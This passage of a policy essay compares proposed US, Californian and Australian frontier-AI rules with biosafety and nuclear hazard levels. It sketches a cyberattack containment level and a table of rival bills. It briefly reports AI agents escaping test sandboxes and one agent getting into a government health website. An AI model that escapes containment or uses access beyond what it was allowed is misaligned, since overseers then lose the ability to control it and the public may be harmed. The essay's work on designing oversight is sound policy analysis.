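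Kelly models the scale on both nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three categories according to how far serious harm from an accident could spread: beyond the site, across the site, or only close to the material. It mainly compares the amount of radioactive material with set thresholds, and it assumes that the safety equipment does not help. A biosafety level depends on both the agent and what people plan to do with it. Kelly's principle that riskier models need stronger protection is closer to the nuclear approach, and it would repeat a weakness of Anthropic's original safety levels, which largely ignored the planned work. The agencies could use both methods by grading each model with its safeguards off and then choosing containment for each kind of work.

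Kelly also makes US pathogen rules sound stricter than they are. He writes that America doesn't let companies decide for themselves how to handle deadly pathogens. That is true of select agents, but a private company that works with other pathogens and takes no NIH money follows the BMBL largely by choice, though workplace safety law still applies.

### How one level might read

Kelly's plan does not include text for any of the levels. The illustration below, for Level 3 of 4 for cyberattack, draws on laboratory practice and the failures of 2026. Its numbers are invented.

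- Model: with its safeguards off, it breaks into a well-defended practice network without human help in at least one attempt in ten, or the developer cannot show that the rate is lower.
- Work covered: any run with the hacking safeguards off, including training runs that the developer expects to produce this ability. Ordinary customer use with the safeguards on falls under Level 2.
- Enclosure: no internet access, and two barriers that share no component. A team from outside the project must try to break out before work starts.
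- Staff: one named official is responsible and reachable. Anyone on duty may stop a run, and drills must show that they can do so within five minutes.
- Weights: protection against criminal groups and disgruntled employees, as at RAND's SL3.
- Reports: the company tells a federal examiner within 24 hours when any barrier fails, even if the next one holds.
- Breach: the examiner may suspend this kind of work until the company has repaired the fault, and the company may appeal.

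OpenAI's sandboxes would have failed the enclosure rule in July because they shared a service. The rule for weights goes no higher than SL3 because SL4's limits on outgoing data would make it nearly impossible to serve the public.

The one-in-ten line is harder to apply than to write because it takes many attempts to show that a model is below it. A model that failed 30 attempts in a row could still plausibly have a true success rate as high as 10%, so a developer would need more than 30 straight failures. A line of one in 100 would take more than 300. These figures assume that the testers got the model's best performance.

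### Who would write the text

CDC and NIH recruit more than 200 people from scientific societies, federal agencies and the public to write the BMBL. Besides the four biosafety levels, the manual contains short statements on the hazards of known pathogens and the recommended precautions for each. NIST could assemble a similar group for AI, including company engineers and independent critics. The group could write a statement for each frontier model on what the model can do without safeguards, how it behaves when breaking rules would help it complete a task, and what containment each kind of work needs.

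An AI group would have to revise its guidance faster than the BMBL, whose current edition came out about eleven years after the previous one. The group could keep the levels fairly stable and revise only the statements. But if a statement took even a year to write, the model's successor might come out first, so the group would need a small permanent staff and early access to models.

NIST could just as easily produce advice that nobody has to follow. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell proposed in October that NIST write standards for dangerous AI systems, including agents that escape secure test environments. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* welcomes the choice of NIST because its guidance is usually voluntary and flexible, and companies are usually eager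 to adopt it. A coalition letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) instead asks for standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable."

The biosafety manual partly supports Cato, since laboratories follow it without a general law. But many of them have a funder or regulator that expects them to, while frontier AI companies have no such funder or regulator for most of their work. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up only voluntary government testing and explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the details of its cybersecurity testing framework, and argues that the government is still learning and has little to hide. But companies will find it hard to plan around a secret standard, and outsiders can't tell if officials weaken it.

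### What the rival proposals would cover

Random Lengths News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom released California's recommendations on 18 November, the day after Kelly's announcement. Anthropic's draft federal bill had become public a month earlier, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises its terms. On 30 November, Dario Amodei published broader proposals. Common Dreams (2026) describes them and his critics' replies.

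House members have also introduced the FRONTIER Act (summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the AI Kill Switch Act (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership*, 2026), and the American AI Security Act (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

| Proposal | Does it reach work before release? | Who checks | On breach |
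|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's framework | Yes, while the company builds the model | Federal examiners inside the company | Specific penalties only for defence AI |
| California's recommendations | Yes, at every stage of training and development | Independent testers, under state standards | The state could order an emergency shutdown; the announcement mentions no fines |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Partly, through tests and regular reviews | Registered outside evaluators | A judge could halt a model that posed an extreme, imminent risk |
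| Amodei's proposals | Yes, before training and internal use | Independent evaluators inside the company | The government could block unsafe models |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, including risks from internal use | Private verifiers with a government licence | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, only systems offered to others | Department of Homeland Security, after incidents | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
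| American AI Security Act | Only a review of up to 60 days before release | National Security Agency | Release generally waits until the developer follows the agency's recommendations |

California's "risk-containment protocols" cover only verified procedures for shutting a model down, whereas laboratory containment mostly tries to stop the hazard from getting out. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. California can probably begin sooner than Congress, because Newsom has already signed laws that set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

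Anthropic's bill would let the government stop a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask a judge for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has done that much harm. An escape could still qualify before it did any damage, but the department would have to persuade a judge that harm on that scale was imminent. By contrast, a BSL-3 laboratory must immediately report even a potential exposure to NIH.

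The government's abrupt order in June gives Anthropic some reason to want a judge involved. But a court could also review orders to stop smaller breaches, so involving a judge does not require such a high threshold.

Amodei's proposals are considerably stronger than his company's bill. He would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. He also wants states to be largely free to adopt stronger protections, while the bill would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked much of the essay but pointed out that the October bill attempted none of it. He thinks people should judge Anthropic by the bills it supports, which seems fair.

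Other critics think even the stronger version is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast." Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so case-by-case approval may give dangerous work official approval. This is also a serious objection to hazard levels. The scientists at Asilomar faced similar uncertainty and began with strict rules, but NIH could relax its rules because years of experiments went well, whereas each more capable AI model makes the earlier good record less informative.

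The Kill Switch Act is flawed because it counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face breach began in a test with an unreleased model, so it would probably not have counted. A biosafety rule with the same exemption would not cover accidents during experiments. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies gaps in regulation, including the lack of controls on internal deployment and training, enforceable containment and a power to stop.

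Fines also need to suit the size of the company. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $2 million would soon ruin it. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns about $137 million a day and could absorb the same fine, which would take about 1.5% of its revenue. For the largest companies, an order to stop work would matter more than a fine.

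*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so compulsory federal hazard levels would need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. Republican senator Ted Cruz told the Associated Press that he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, carried by WFTV).

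### Is AI too general for one regulator?

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball argues that a single licensing body could not understand all the risks of a technology this general. He also fears that the AI industry or its opponents would put political pressure on a body with so much power. He prefers public reporting on the most serious risks, specialised government testing, and private organisations such as METR that inspect the largest developers.

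NIH, CDC, the Department of Agriculture and local committees share the oversight of biology, which has never had a single licensing body. Kelly's plan would similarly have several agencies write the hazard levels, which would cover only three kinds of catastrophe. His examiners would stay out of content moderation and business decisions. A regulator with this limited role would not need to understand every use of AI, just as a biosafety committee doesn't need to judge whether a new drug is worth its price.

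Dividing the work can also leave known faults unrepaired. Several organisations knew about the faulty drains at Pirbright, but none repaired them. An AI law would therefore have to name one agency responsible for each company's containment.

Ball's private inspectors could be part of such a system. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. ARI (2026) proposed in August that accredited private verifiers might assist, while the government alone could impose binding consequences. This seems better than relying only on private inspectors, because an inspector who can only publish a bad report has little power over a company that decides to carry on.

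Ball's worry about political pressure is harder to answer. An agency could lower a hazard level to please a company or raise one to punish it. Published levels, written reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder, and the select agent programme shows that a regulator can work under such rules. But these safeguards would not stop a government that openly wanted weak standards.

### Can smaller companies afford the rules?

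Compliance usually takes a smaller share of a large company's revenue. If meeting the rules cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $50 billion. The leading developers might therefore welcome rules that keep out competitors.

Most of the proposals try to avoid this by exempting smaller companies. Anthropic's framework, on which its bill is based, covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that handles anthrax has to follow the same safety rules however small its budget. Hazard levels would be fairer in this respect, since a small company would have little to do if its model were harmless but would need strong containment if its model were very dangerous.

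Biosafety rules have favored large institutions in some cases but not in others. Many small research groups at a university can share a biosafety committee and ordinary BSL-2 rooms, but the highest containment is so expensive that few institutions have it. Yet in 1978 Genentech, then a tiny start-up, beat a Harvard team to making human insulin in bacteria. Genentech assembled the gene chemically, and the NIH rules were much less strict for synthetic DNA than for DNA taken from human cells. A graded system can therefore reward a company that finds a safer method.

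The government could also build shared test enclosures and let smaller AI developers use them, as several research groups might use one BSL-3 laboratory. The developers would still have to trust the operator with their models.

### Would the work move abroad?

The Harvard team's experience also supports the objection that strict rules move work elsewhere. Its experiment required the highest level of containment, and the team had no suitable laboratory at home, so it took the work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. That laboratory had strong containment, so the move was not a serious setback for safety.

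A less reassuring case came in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. NIH later withdrew some of his funding. It could enforce its funding conditions on his work abroad because he still depended on American grants, but it could not enforce them on scientists without such grants.

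Cambridge had binding rules and still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, because companies wanted to be near Harvard, MIT and the people who worked there. Frontier AI developers also depend on skilled staff, investors and huge data centres, which are difficult to move quickly. An individual test is easier to move, since a company can run it on rented computers in another country within minutes.

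Governments can limit this by regulating access to their markets. On 10 November, Australia announced that it would legislate safety and security requirements for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls at all stages of development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. The government has not yet decided the penalties or which models the law will cover.

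Australia's approach would cover a company wherever it ran its tests, but only if the company wanted Australian customers. A developer that stayed out of the market, or published its weights for anyone to download, would have little reason to comply. Australia still has good reason to try, because one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website in June, and rules that applied only to laboratories in Australia would not have covered the test it came from.
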